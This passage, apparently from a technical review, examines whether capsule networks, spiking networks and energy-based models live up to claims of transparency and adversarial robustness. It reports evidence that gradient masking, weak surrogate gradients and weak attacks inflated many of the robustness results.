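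A standard attack that could change each pixel by up to about 8 on a scale of 255 reduced the ordinary ResNet's accuracy to 0% and the capsule network's to 17.3%. The vote attack reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83%. On SVHN, the capsule network's accuracy was 34.8% under the standard attack and 8.1% under the vote attack. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from gradient masking. The capsule network still did slightly better than the ordinary one, but Gu and colleagues declined to call it more robust, because it had more parameters and a better attack might remove the remaining advantage.

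Adversarial training brought the two networks' accuracy under attack closer together. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had 79.5% accuracy on clean images and 43.9% under attack. The capsule network had 75.0% on clean images and 43.7% under the vote attack. Adding vote attacks to the training raised the capsule network's accuracy under attack only to 44.1%. On SVHN, its accuracy under attack stayed slightly below the ordinary network's.

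The vote attack also made the detector less effective. On Fashion-MNIST, adding it to the attack by Qin and colleagues raised the share of attacks that succeeded undetected from 78.2% to 86.1%. The comparable figure for a convolutional network whose decoder received one class was 81.2%, so the capsule network no longer did better on this dataset.

### Whether a parse tree forms

These tests concern reliability, while the case for transparency depended on the parse tree. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues looked for such a tree in 121 architectures with one to eight layers of routing. They trained 81 on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10.

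If the links describe individual images, they have to change from one image to the next. The researchers measured how much a capsule's coupling to each parent varied over many images and compared it with a perfect router, which sends everything from each image to a single parent and uses all the parents equally often. With four parents, each coupling of a perfect router is 1 for a quarter of the images and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(¼ × ¾), or about 0.43. Dividing each measured standard deviation by this number and adding the results gives roughly the number of parents the capsule switches between. A perfect router scores 4, a capsule that switches evenly between two parents scores about 2.3, and one that uses the same parent every time scores 0.

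Mitterreiter and colleagues trained ten copies of a network with four routing layers and up to sixteen capsules per layer. The scores for how much the routing varied were 4.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 3.8, from the lowest routing layer to the highest. The low scores in the two middle layers mean that an active capsule's route was mostly fixed. The top layer varied more, probably because the training loss acts on it directly. A fixed diagram of links can't show how a particular image divides into parts, although it might be easy to read.

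The 2017 network had only one routing layer, so it had no middle layers. Similar networks did vary their routes for digits, and the best one scored 3.1 out of 10. But on CIFAR-10, the best network with a single routing layer scored 0.6 out of 10, so its links hardly changed from image to image.

The capsules did not behave like parts either. A part should be present in some images and absent from others, but all sixteen primary capsules were active for every image. The researchers had replaced the original convolutional layers with a version in which each capsule receives information from the whole image, so this result may not carry over to the 2017 design. They did include that design in their viewpoint test, which compared the capsules' lengths before and after rotating, shearing, scaling and shifting the digits. The lengths should stay the same when an object turns or moves, and this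 property was meant to let the network recognize objects from new viewpoints. In every network tested, the lengths matched less closely as the changes grew.

### Why dead capsules stay dead

Many capsules in the higher layers were dead, meaning they had stopped responding to any image. In the ten copies, an average of 63% of the capsules in the layer below the output were dead, which left about six to represent ten digits. Mitterreiter and colleagues report that at most 84% of capsules were dead in any experiment, but their appendix lists a layer in which 29 of 32 capsules, or 91%, were dead.

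They explained this with the gradient. A capsule u sends a parent capsule the vote û = Wu. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vote, the gradient for the matrix W is g times u, and the gradient for u is the sum of g times W over all the parents. The gradient for W therefore depends on the size of u, and the gradient for u on the size of W. If W and u are single numbers equal to 0.01, their gradients are one-hundredth as large as they would be if both were 1. If both reach zero, both gradients are zero and the capsule can't recover. This agreed with the measurements, in which capsules whose length fell to zero during training stayed there and their weights stopped changing.

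Capsules in the output layer do not go dead because the loss acts directly on their length. Hinton and colleagues had already met the problem of dead capsules when designing matrix capsules, and wrote that they began training with a small margin in the loss to avoid it in the earlier layers.

Mitterreiter and colleagues also compared routing with attention in transformers, which they think avoids this problem. Routing may leave a parent capsule without input, whereas attention gives every receiving token weights that sum to one.

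If dead capsules waste parameters, giving every vote equal weight should improve accuracy, because every parent then receives input. On the distorted digits, it raised accuracy by three to eight percentage points in all 21 networks for which the researchers list both results. They wrote that equal weights also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their table shows that routing matched or beat equal weights in all 21 comparisons. One network with three routing layers scored 76% with routing and 20% without it. Routing can evidently help a deep capsule network learn, even when it doesn't build a parse tree.

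### Depth and large images

Capsule networks need several layers to represent a parse tree of whole objects, their parts and the parts of those parts, but their accuracy fell as researchers added layers. In the same experiments, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 79% with two routing layers, 69% with four and 43% with six. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) had already attributed vanishing gradients in stacked capsule layers to routing, and proposed a replacement whose simplified form has no repeated rounds.

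Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested five routing methods and found that they often did worse than equal or even random link strengths. In most cases routing pushed the links towards all or nothing without changing the network's answer. The finished links would show a clear tree, with each part assigned to one parent, but the network would usually have given the same answer before the tree became clear. This is a particular problem for transparency, because the links would then be a poor explanation of the answer.

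Hinton had named large datasets as the real test of capsules. The best ImageNet accuracy that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find for a capsule network was 60.07%, from a 2019 variant with a different form of routing. The best transformer and convolutional networks they cite scored 90.88% and 90.02%. The systems differed greatly in size and training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of capsules alone. Mitterreiter and colleagues found no ImageNet result for the original design. Its routing layer has 1.5 million parameters for MNIST, but by their calculation it would need about 44 billion for ordinary ImageNet pictures, because every primary capsule has a separate matrix for each of the thousand classes.

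### Later designs and the designers' own account

Most of these criticisms concern the 2017 network, and some later designs did better. In the affNIST comparison by Gu, Tresp and Hu, matrix capsules scored 93.1% and stacked capsule autoencoders 92.2%, far above the 2017 network's 79% and close to the 94.1% of the ordinary network with pooling. *RobCaps* (2023) found that a deeper capsule design had advantages in robustness to distortions and attacks. Mitterreiter and colleagues did not test these variants, but they expected similar trouble wherever routing uses a softmax to divide each child's output, as it does in many of them.

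Hinton and his co-authors kept the part–whole hierarchy but changed how to build it. Stacked capsule autoencoders (2019) and Flow Capsules (2021) both aim to learn better capsules in the lowest layer. This is a sensible place to start, because the lowest capsules in the 2023 tests changed their lengths when a digit moved, and no routing rule can build a reliable parse tree from capsules that do this. Hinton's GLOM proposal (2021) would build a parse tree for each image without routing, but in 2023 Mitterreiter and colleagues described it as not yet implemented.

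Hinton and Sabour, two of the designers of capsule networks, co-wrote two papers that explain why using reconstructions to detect adversarial images would not carry over to harder images. Frosst and colleagues noted that two photographs can have similar content and still differ greatly pixel by pixel, so on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet a large mismatch between an image and its reconstruction is weak evidence that the image is adversarial. Qin and colleagues added that a capsule for one class can't reasonably encode a whole ImageNet scene, with its background and other objects. The objection also applies to training, where the same decoder had helped make the capsules' numbers readable.

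Asked for his major contributions in a June 2024 interview (University of Edinburgh, 2024), Hinton named Boltzmann machines, distributed representations, backpropagation and several others, but not capsules. He also said that each new way of displaying what a neural network was doing had shown him that his beliefs about it were wrong.

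## Spiking networks, readable spikes and resistance to attack

Spiking networks keep the layers and weights of ordinary networks but change what the neurons send to one another. An ordinary neuron outputs a number such as 0.37, while a spiking neuron outputs either 1 (a spike) or 0 at each time step. Advocates expected this to make the networks easier to read, since a spike is a definite event at a definite time. They also expected the networks to be harder to fool, since a small change to the input might not add or remove any spikes.

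### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total called the membrane potential. At each step the neuron retains a fraction λ of its potential V and adds the new input I, which is the weighted sum of the incoming spikes:

V(t) = λV(t − 1) + I(t).

When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its potential returns to 0. Suppose the threshold is 1 and λ is 0.9, so that a tenth of the potential leaks away at each step. A constant input of 0.3 then produces a spike at step 4, and a constant input of 0.25 produces one at step 5:

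| Step | Potential with input 0.3 | Potential with input 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.813 | 0.678 |
| 4 | 1.032 (spike) | 0.860 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 1.024 (spike) |

For a constant input I, the potential after n steps without a spike is I(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 this approaches ten times the input, so an input of 0.09 levels off at 0.9 and never causes a spike. A smaller λ means more leak and fewer spikes. An input of 0.3 takes four steps to cause a spike with λ = 0.9 and five with λ = 0.8, while with λ = 0.7 the potential approaches the threshold but never reaches it.

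Many small changes in input don't affect the neuron's output. Any constant input between about 0.291 and 0.369 causes a spike at step 4, and the reset then erases the difference, so raising the input from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the output unchanged. But lowering it from 0.295 to 0.285 delays the spike by a step. The rounding therefore hides some small changes and magnifies others, and an attacker can choose a change that it magnifies.

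### Rate codes, timing codes and surrogate gradients

Spikes can carry information in how often a neuron fires (a rate code) or in when it fires (a timing code). Over twenty steps, the neuron above fires five times with an input of 0.3 and four times with an input of 0.25. After the first five steps, it has fired once with either input but at different times, so only a timing code can distinguish the two inputs at that point.

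Direct coding feeds an image into the network by giving the first layer the same pixel values at every step. Poisson coding turns each pixel into random spikes, and the probability of a spike at each step equals the pixel's brightness.

Training such a network by backpropagation runs into a problem with the slope. A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its slope is undefined there and zero everywhere else, and multiplying by zero at every neuron would leave nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore use a surrogate gradient, a smooth substitute for the missing slope. The network still sends ordinary spikes on the forward run, and the substitute appears only in the backward pass. A common choice is a triangle centred on the threshold,

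max(0, γ − |V − 1|) / γ²,

where γ sets the width. For a neuron with a potential of 0.7, the surrogate slope is 0.7 if γ is 1 and zero if γ is 0.25. The alternative is conversion, in which engineers train an ordinary network, copy its weights and adjust the thresholds until the firing rates match the original activations.

The finished network does not use the surrogate to compute its answers. An attacker who wants a gradient must choose a surrogate too, and the best one for training may not be the best for an attack.

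Engineers accept these complications mainly because spiking networks can save energy. An ordinary layer multiplies and adds for every connection, whereas a spiking layer just adds a weight when a spike arrives. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, note that this saves energy if the neurons fire rarely enough. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, cite a comparison in which a spiking network used 0.66 millijoules per MNIST digit and an ordinary one used 111, a 168-fold saving. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 102 and 1,035, a saving of about ten times. These savings are separate from the promises of transparency and reliability, since a network can use little energy and still be unreadable and easy to fool.

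### Reading a network laid out on a brain map

The best-known transparency claim for spiking networks concerns NeuCube, which Nikola Kasabov of Auckland University of Technology introduced in 2014. NeuCube arranges its neurons in three dimensions according to a map of the brain. For EEG data, it converts the signal from each scalp electrode into spikes that enter the network at the matching location. Training without labels then strengthens a connection when the sending neuron tends to fire just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. A separate output layer learns to classify the recordings, for example by the person's task or diagnosis.

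After training, researchers draw the strongest connections on the brain map and compare the pictures for different groups of people. They also extract rules that link activity in certain places and at certain times to a class. Each neuron is labelled with a position that the designers assign in advance, whereas a hidden neuron in an ordinary network has no such label. Neurons that lie between the electrodes receive only spikes relayed by the model, so a strong connection there is a property of the model and may not reflect the person's brain.

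The evidence for these readings is mostly that the classifier is accurate and that the readings match what neuroscientists already expected. Neither shows that the classifier relied on the connections in the picture. An ablation could test this by removing the connections named in a rule and checking whether the predicted class changes. Testing whether the pictures are useful would take a separate experiment with the clinicians or researchers meant to use them.

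### Explanation tools for spiking networks

Researchers have also had to build post-hoc explanation tools for spiking networks, which casts doubt on the claim that people can read the spikes directly. In *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Frontiers in Neuroscience, 2023), Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch adapted tools that score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. They checked the scores by altering the pixels or spikes rated most important and measuring the effect on the network's answer. The tools found influential pixels and spikes, and ran much faster than methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs. The choice of input coding noticeably affected which features the tools rated important.

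That check is more direct than the evidence usually given for NeuCube, but it supports the explanation tools rather than the claim that spikes are readable. The tools also need a surrogate gradient, and a different surrogate could in principle give a different explanation. A thesis from Auckland University of Technology, NeuCube's home university, calls spiking networks black boxes. It explains them through an ordinary network, and the explanation holds only to the extent that both networks reach their answers for the same reasons.

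*Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that helps show how much information there is to read in the timing of spikes. The researchers took trained image classifiers and shuffled each neuron's spikes, which preserves their number but destroys their timing. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a typical network fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, and none of the five networks lost as much as a point. Accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 75.4% on a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, which reports changes in brightness as they happen and so produces data with real timing.

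These networks evidently use a rate code. With eight time steps, a neuron can fire zero to eight times, so its rate has nine possible values. This makes the network close to an ordinary one with activations rounded to nine levels, and there is little reason to expect rounded activations to be easier to understand. *Advancing Training Efficiency of Deep Spiking Neural Networks through Rate-based Backpropagation* (2024) likewise treats rates as the main thing surrogate-gradient training captures, and uses this to simplify training.

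Spike timing can matter. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, found that spiking networks retain both rate and timing information, and built an attack that uses both. The shuffling result applies to the deep image classifiers used for most claims about robustness, but not directly to NeuCube, whose learning rule depends on the order of spikes.

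### The claim of inherent robustness

Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, gave two reasons why spiking networks should resist attack without special training. First, the input is discrete because Poisson coding turns each pixel into ones and zeros. A small change in brightness may therefore disappear, and the effect should be stronger with fewer time steps because there is less averaging. Second, in their test, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron reduced the difference between a clean image and its adversarial version from 0.6 to 0.3, while an ordinary neuron left it unchanged.

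The experiments supported both ideas. Cutting the number of steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under a one-step attack by about five points, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.4 points. Increasing the leak, by lowering λ to 0.95, added three to six points. However, the neuron's output was also coarser than its input, and halving a difference helps only if the next layer doesn't respond more strongly to what is left.

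In the main comparison, the networks faced images in which each pixel could change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 255. The white-box tests used a surrogate gradient for the spiking networks. In the transfer tests the attacker made the images on a separately trained ordinary network and showed the same images to every target. These are the accuracies under a seven-step attack, for spiking networks that were converted and then trained further with surrogate gradients:

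| Network and dataset | White-box, ordinary | White-box, spiking | Transfer, ordinary | Transfer, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 16.5% |

The white-box results were poor even before anyone improved the attack. On CIFAR-10, both spiking networks scored below the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network did better. Networks converted without further training were no more robust than ordinary ones. Sharmin and colleagues attributed this to the converted networks' 2,500 time steps, which averaged away the rounding.

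Sharmin and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on the transfer tests, in which every network was given the same images. But those images were made with an ordinary network, and Xu and colleagues later found that adversarial images transfer poorly between spiking networks and other kinds. Poor transfer can't fully explain the result, because a spiking target also did slightly better on images made with another spiking network, by 17.0% to 13.8%. Still, as with dense associative memory, resisting transferred images is weak evidence of white-box robustness. The same year, *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020) reported attack success rates above 99% on most benchmarks, but still concluded that spiking networks were more robust than ordinary ones.

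Researchers who accepted the idea soon raised doubts. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) found that, with direct coding, using fewer time steps lowered clean accuracy and brought no significant gain under attack. It concluded that ordinary training was not enough to bring out the networks' inherent robustness and proposed training with crafted noise instead.

### Attacks with a different surrogate

Xu and colleagues tested how much the attacker's choice of surrogate matters. They ran the same strong many-step attack on each trained network with seven different surrogates, changing only the surrogate in the backward pass. The table gives the share of images still classified correctly after the attack, out of those the network had classified correctly before it. The CIFAR-10 attack could change each pixel by up to about 8 out of 255, and the ImageNet attack by up to about 1.6. Neither network had any defence.

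| Attacker's surrogate | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 5.4% | 20.3% |
| Error function | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Piecewise linear | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| Sigmoid | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| Rectangle | 24.9% | 56.2% |
| Piecewise exponential | 80.4% | 18.8% |
| Fast sigmoid | 82.6% | 32.6% |

The CIFAR-10 network would have looked remarkably robust if a researcher had attacked it using the fast sigmoid as the surrogate gradient, and very fragile with the arctangent. No single surrogate is a safe choice, since the piecewise exponential produced almost the weakest attack on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on ImageNet. This is gradient masking again, but here anyone who evaluates a spiking network has to choose a surrogate gradient and can choose a bad one without noticing.

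In the same test, the network from HIRE-SNN still classified 68.7% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker used the least effective surrogate, but only 1.5% with the most effective one. With another method designed for spiking networks, which controls how information is spread over the time steps, accuracy was below 0.5% whichever surrogate the attacker used.

Bu and colleagues used their finding about rates to design a better gradient. Their attack treats each neuron as a curve from average input to firing rate and follows its slope, instead of tracing the potential through every time step. For a neuron without leak, the slope is constant up to twice the threshold and zero beyond it. Against an undefended ResNet-17 on CIFAR-10, a one-step attack with the usual surrogate gradient left 15.8% of images correctly classified, and the rate-based version left 7.1%. With five steps, the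 usual attack already left less than 0.1%.

They also tested the claim about leak. They trained six spiking networks with λ between 0.5 and 1 and compared them with an ordinary network with rounded activations. This is a good baseline because its activations are also discrete, but it doesn't use spikes. Under the usual attack, the spiking networks did about as well as the ordinary one. Under the rate-based attack, they all did worse, regardless of the leak.

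By 2025 attackers were fitting the surrogate gradient to the network they were attacking. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) measures the spread of a network's membrane potentials and uses a bell curve of the same width, shifted slightly above the threshold. On one undefended ResNet-18, the success rate of a one-step attack ranged from 27.2% with a narrow rectangle to 79.6% with the fitted curve. The rectangle used in training reached only 52.4%, so reusing the designers' surrogate did not give the strongest attack. With many steps, the fitted attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image tested.

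The same paper also tests an attack on event-camera data, which is arguably a fairer test than still photographs because it is the natural input for spiking networks. The attack flips individual pixels from 0 to 1 or back, then keeps the flips that matter and undoes the rest. On the event-camera version of CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 82 of 100 recordings by changing fewer than 800 pixels, about 0.24% of the input. Without that limit, it succeeded on all 100, changing a median of 303 pixels.

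Poisson coding is the best remaining case for robustness without adversarial training. In Bu and colleagues' tests, the rate-based five-step attack succeeded on only 57.1% of images for a network with Poisson inputs, against almost 100% for directly coded ones. The Poisson network was also less accurate on clean images, at 86.7% instead of about 93%. Its resistance may be only partly real, because there are signs that the attack was too weak. The attack did slightly worse with five steps than with one, which is a symptom of masked gradients, and random inputs are known to mask gradients. When the one-step attack ran the network for twice as long, which averages out some of the randomness, its success rose from 58.0% to 60.5%.

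### Robustness from adversarial training

Many of the higher robustness scores for spiking networks come from adversarial training, which also works on ordinary networks. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2023), spikes alone gave no protection against a twenty-step attack on CIFAR-10 images, with changes to each pixel value capped at the usual 8/255. An undefended spiking network classified 93.7% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones, while an undefended ordinary network scored 95.1% and 0.09%.

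They then adversarially trained ordinary networks, converted them to spiking ones, and adjusted the weights and thresholds with a little more adversarial training. They attacked the resulting networks using nineteen ways of estimating the gradient, including triangles, rectangles and exponential curves of several widths and a rate-based estimate, and counted an image as safe only if every version of the attack failed on it. The table compares this with the usual test, which uses only the surrogate gradient from training. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. TRADES penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images, and MART gives extra weight to images that the network gets wrong.

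| Adversarial training | Ordinary network | Spiking, training surrogate only | Spiking, all nineteen estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.2% | 37.4% | 13.2% |
| TRADES | 32.9% | 62.0% | 19.7% |
| MART | 27.5% | 49.9% | 17.8% |

Each spiking network looks almost twice as robust as the ordinary network it came from under the customary test, but is less robust under the stronger one. The comparison is uneven, because the spiking networks faced nineteen attacks and the ordinary ones faced only one. However, Özdenizci and Legenstein also tested the ordinary networks with AutoAttack, a demanding standard collection of attacks. The TRADES network kept 27.6% accuracy, while its spiking version kept 16.1% under the strongest attack they used on it.

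The same test lowered earlier results. SNN-RAT, then the leading method for adversarially training spiking networks directly, had a published accuracy of 21.2% under a seven-step attack. Özdenizci and Legenstein reproduced that figure with the original surrogate, but got 13.5% when they used all nineteen estimates. Their evaluations also passed the usual checks for masked gradients. But these checks cannot show whether a better surrogate exists, so passing them is only weak evidence that a spiking network is robust.

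Spiking networks did better than ordinary ones against an attacker without gradients. The Square Attack changes patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake. After 5,000 tries per image, the spiking network from standard adversarial training still classified 50.2% of images correctly, against 33.0% for the ordinary network. The attack doesn't use surrogates, so a bad surrogate can't explain the result. A spiking network may therefore be harder to attack for someone who can only send queries. But it classified only 13.2% correctly under the white-box attack, so successful changes existed for most of the images on which the random search failed.

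Robustness also depends on whether a spiking network is adversarially trained directly or converted from an ordinary network that was. Sharmin and colleagues had found converted networks less robust than those trained with surrogate gradients, and this became the accepted view. Özdenizci and Legenstein found that conversion from an adversarially trained network gave about twice the robust accuracy of direct adversarial training, 13.2% against 6.7%. The robustness came from the ordinary network, and some of it did not carry over to the spiking one. Their most robust ordinary network, trained against changes of up to 8, kept 45.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best spiking version derived from it kept 26.9% under the twenty-step attack.

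Xu and colleagues found much the same with two adversarial training methods borrowed from ordinary networks. The network trained with the more robust method, which uses millions of extra generated images, kept 65.9% of its correct classifications when the attack used the least effective surrogate and 44.0% when it used the most effective. Its clean accuracy was only 66.8%, so about 29% of all images were classified correctly both before and after the stronger attack. The fitted surrogate from 2025 had an even larger effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, raising the success rate of a many-step attack from 28.2% to 62.2%.

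### Evaluations in 2025

Some groups have adopted the stricter standard. Schmolli and colleagues warn that attacking with the training surrogate can "give a false sense of security", and they evaluate their own networks with many surrogates. They don't claim that spikes are protective. Their method takes an adversarially trained ordinary network, removes up to 99% of its connections and converts the rest into a small, low-energy spiking network that keeps some of the robustness.

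In *MPD-SGR*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeat the older claim that spiking networks have an "intrinsic robustness advantage" over ordinary ones, but their own comparison gives little support for it. Five earlier defences for spiking networks, tested without adversarial training, kept between 0.08% and 8.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a many-step attack. The paper's new method kept 20.55%, compared with 91.6% on clean images.

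The method discourages membrane potentials from lying close to the threshold, where the surrogate slope is above zero. Training therefore shrinks the gradients that an attacker relies on. For example, if the potentials follow a bell curve centred on the threshold, with a standard deviation equal to the surrogate's half-width, about 68% fall in the sloped region. Moving the centre two standard deviations below the threshold reduces this to about 16%.

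This resembles the saturation penalty of 2017, which Brendel and Bethge defeated by using a less steep curve. The argument for the spiking version is better, because a neuron whose potential is far from the threshold does need a larger change in its input before it starts or stops firing. Jiang and colleagues also report that the improvement holds for several ways of approximating the gradient. The most informative further test would be to use a surrogate fitted to the shifted potentials, since it would still give the attacker a usable slope where the training surrogate gives zero.

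## Energy-based models, from classifiers in 2019 to reasoning systems in 2026

A Hopfield network's energy is a short formula, but a modern energy-based model computes the energy with a deep network, which is as hard to interpret as any other. The network can take an image, or a question with a candidate answer, and it outputs a single number that should be low if the image is realistic or the answer fits. To answer a question, the program searches for an answer with low energy, usually by starting from a random guess and repeatedly adjusting it to lower the energy.

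Energy-based models descend from Hopfield's network and the Boltzmann machines of the 1980s, but the newer ones retain little biology. They are ordinary image networks or transformers trained by backpropagation. Designers of the latest models appeal to psychology instead, comparing the search for an answer to slow, deliberate human thinking. They still hope that a single energy value will show when an input is strange or an answer is wrong.

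### How a deep network learns an energy

An energy function E assigns a probability to every possible image x,

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible images. Nobody can calculate Z for real images, but it cancels when we compare two of them. If one image's energy is lower by 3, the model makes it e³, or about 20, times as likely.

Training lowers the energy of real images. That alone would let the network give every image a low energy, so training also raises the energy of images that are likely under the current model. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, produced these images by starting from random noise or an earlier sample, then repeatedly changing the pixels to lower the energy and adding a little noise at each step. Once the samples resemble the training images, the two adjustments roughly cancel.

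### The energy inside a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that any ordinary classifier already defines an energy. If f₁, f₂, … are its scores for the classes, the energy of the image is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(fₖ(x)).

Suppose a network scores one image (5, 0) for cat and dog, and another (2, −3). The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 5 both times, so the network classifies both images as cats with 99.3% confidence. But the energy of the first image is −log(e⁵ + e⁰), or about −5.0, and that of the second is −log(e² + e⁻³), or about −2.0. This makes the first image about 20 times as likely under the model, and a low enough probability could be used to flag images unlike anything in the training data.

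This difference has no effect on ordinary training, because adding the same number to every score changes neither the class probabilities nor the loss. Grathwohl and colleagues added a second loss term that trains the energy as described above, and called the result a joint energy-based model (JEM). On CIFAR-10, it classified 92.9% of images correctly. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 93.6%, or 95.8% with batch normalization, a standard component that they had removed.

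Training was slow and unstable. Each update needed twenty sampling steps, and each step took about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The models "regularly diverged", and the researchers had to restart them with new settings. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model* (2020) traced part of the instability in such training to a term that the usual gradient omits. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2023, including *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*.

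### Calibration and unfamiliar images

Grathwohl and colleagues tested calibration on CIFAR-100. JEM reached 72.2% accuracy and was almost perfectly calibrated, while an ordinary network of the same design reached 74.2% but was badly overconfident. On CIFAR-10 both were well calibrated. The result is believable but of modest value, since Guo and colleagues had already shown that rescaling a network's scores with one fitted number removes most overconfidence. Unlike rescaling, JEM needs no held-out data, but it was two points less accurate than the ordinary network and requires much more computation.

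The claims about unfamiliar images were a response to *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), which reported that models trained to assign probabilities to CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers. Du and Mordatch tested their energy-based model on house numbers and four other kinds of unfamiliar image. Its average AUROC was 62%, against 47% and 42% for two other types of generative model, where 50% is chance. That average includes a perfect score on random noise, and without it the average was 53%. The model scored 48% on textures and 30% on images of a single colour, so it usually rated a plain coloured square as more familiar than a real photograph from its own dataset.

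Grathwohl and colleagues included an ordinary classifier in their comparison. They scored JEM by its energy, by its confidence, and by how steeply the energy changes around the image. These are the AUROC values for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, confidence | JEM, energy | JEM, confidence | JEM, steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93% | 67% | 89% | 83% |
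| CIFAR-100 | 85% | 67% | 87% | 82% |
| Celebrity faces | 62% | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 77% | 65% | 75% | 78% |
| Random noise | 97% | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Blank images | 99% | 51% | 84% | 75% |
| Average | 85.5% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 82.8% |

The ordinary network did best on average, using only its confidence. JEM was clearly better on faces, and its energy score did better than that of Du and Mordatch's model on four of these six sets. But energy was the weakest of JEM's three scores on every set except random noise. The results support only the claim that energy-based models detect unfamiliar images better than other generative models, which is a low standard.

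*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offered an explanation that applies even to a perfectly trained model. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number came independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the single most likely image would be all zeros, a uniform grey. Yet almost every image drawn would lie about 55 units (√3,072) from it, because there are vastly more images at that distance. A grey square would therefore have the highest probability and still be a sure sign that something was wrong. The paper proposes flagging inputs whose probability is unusually high or unusually low, and this method caught several of the difficult cases. JEM's steepness score rests on similar reasoning. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the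 failure is most common with simple images, which fits the results for blank and single-colour squares.

### Cleaning an image by moving downhill

An adversarial image should have a higher energy than a natural one, because the training data contained nothing like it. A defender could therefore use a few sampling steps to make a suspicious image more natural, then classify the result.

Du and Mordatch tried this on CIFAR-10 with ten cleaning steps. Their model resisted attacks better than a well-known adversarially trained network when each pixel could change by more than 13 on a scale of 0 to 255, but it classified only 49.6% of clean images correctly. Their attack did not follow the gradient through the cleaning steps. When Grathwohl and colleagues repeated the attack with that gradient included, the energy-based model outperformed their adversarially trained network only when each pixel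 could change by more than 18.

Grathwohl and colleagues tested their own classifier with more care than most designers had. They gave the attacker the gradient through the cleaning steps, averaged over several random runs, and restarted the attack from twenty random points. They also ran two attacks that use no gradients. These did worse than the gradient attack, which they took as evidence that the gradients were not misleading. Then *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than fifty published models, including JEM. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10:

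| Cleaning steps | Limit of 8, reported | Limit of 8, AutoAttack | Limit of 4, reported | Limit of 4, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.36% | 50.8% | 42.55% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.15% | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.92% | 72.6% | 47.97% |

At the usual limit of 8, ten cleaning steps had seemed to add 28 points of accuracy, but under AutoAttack they added fewer than four. The cleaning had mostly made the network harder to attack without making it much more robust. One component of AutoAttack, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, alone reduced the ten-step version's accuracy to 11.69%. The earlier check against gradient-free attacks had ruled out useless gradients, but not the possibility that the original gradient attack was too weak.

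The energy training itself did help. With changes of up to 4 and no cleaning, JEM kept 42.55% accuracy, whereas an undefended network can fall to zero at a limit of 2. This narrower claim has held up so far, though AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and one designed for JEM might lower its accuracy further. At a limit of 8, an early adversarially trained network kept 44% accuracy in the same test, more than four times JEM's.

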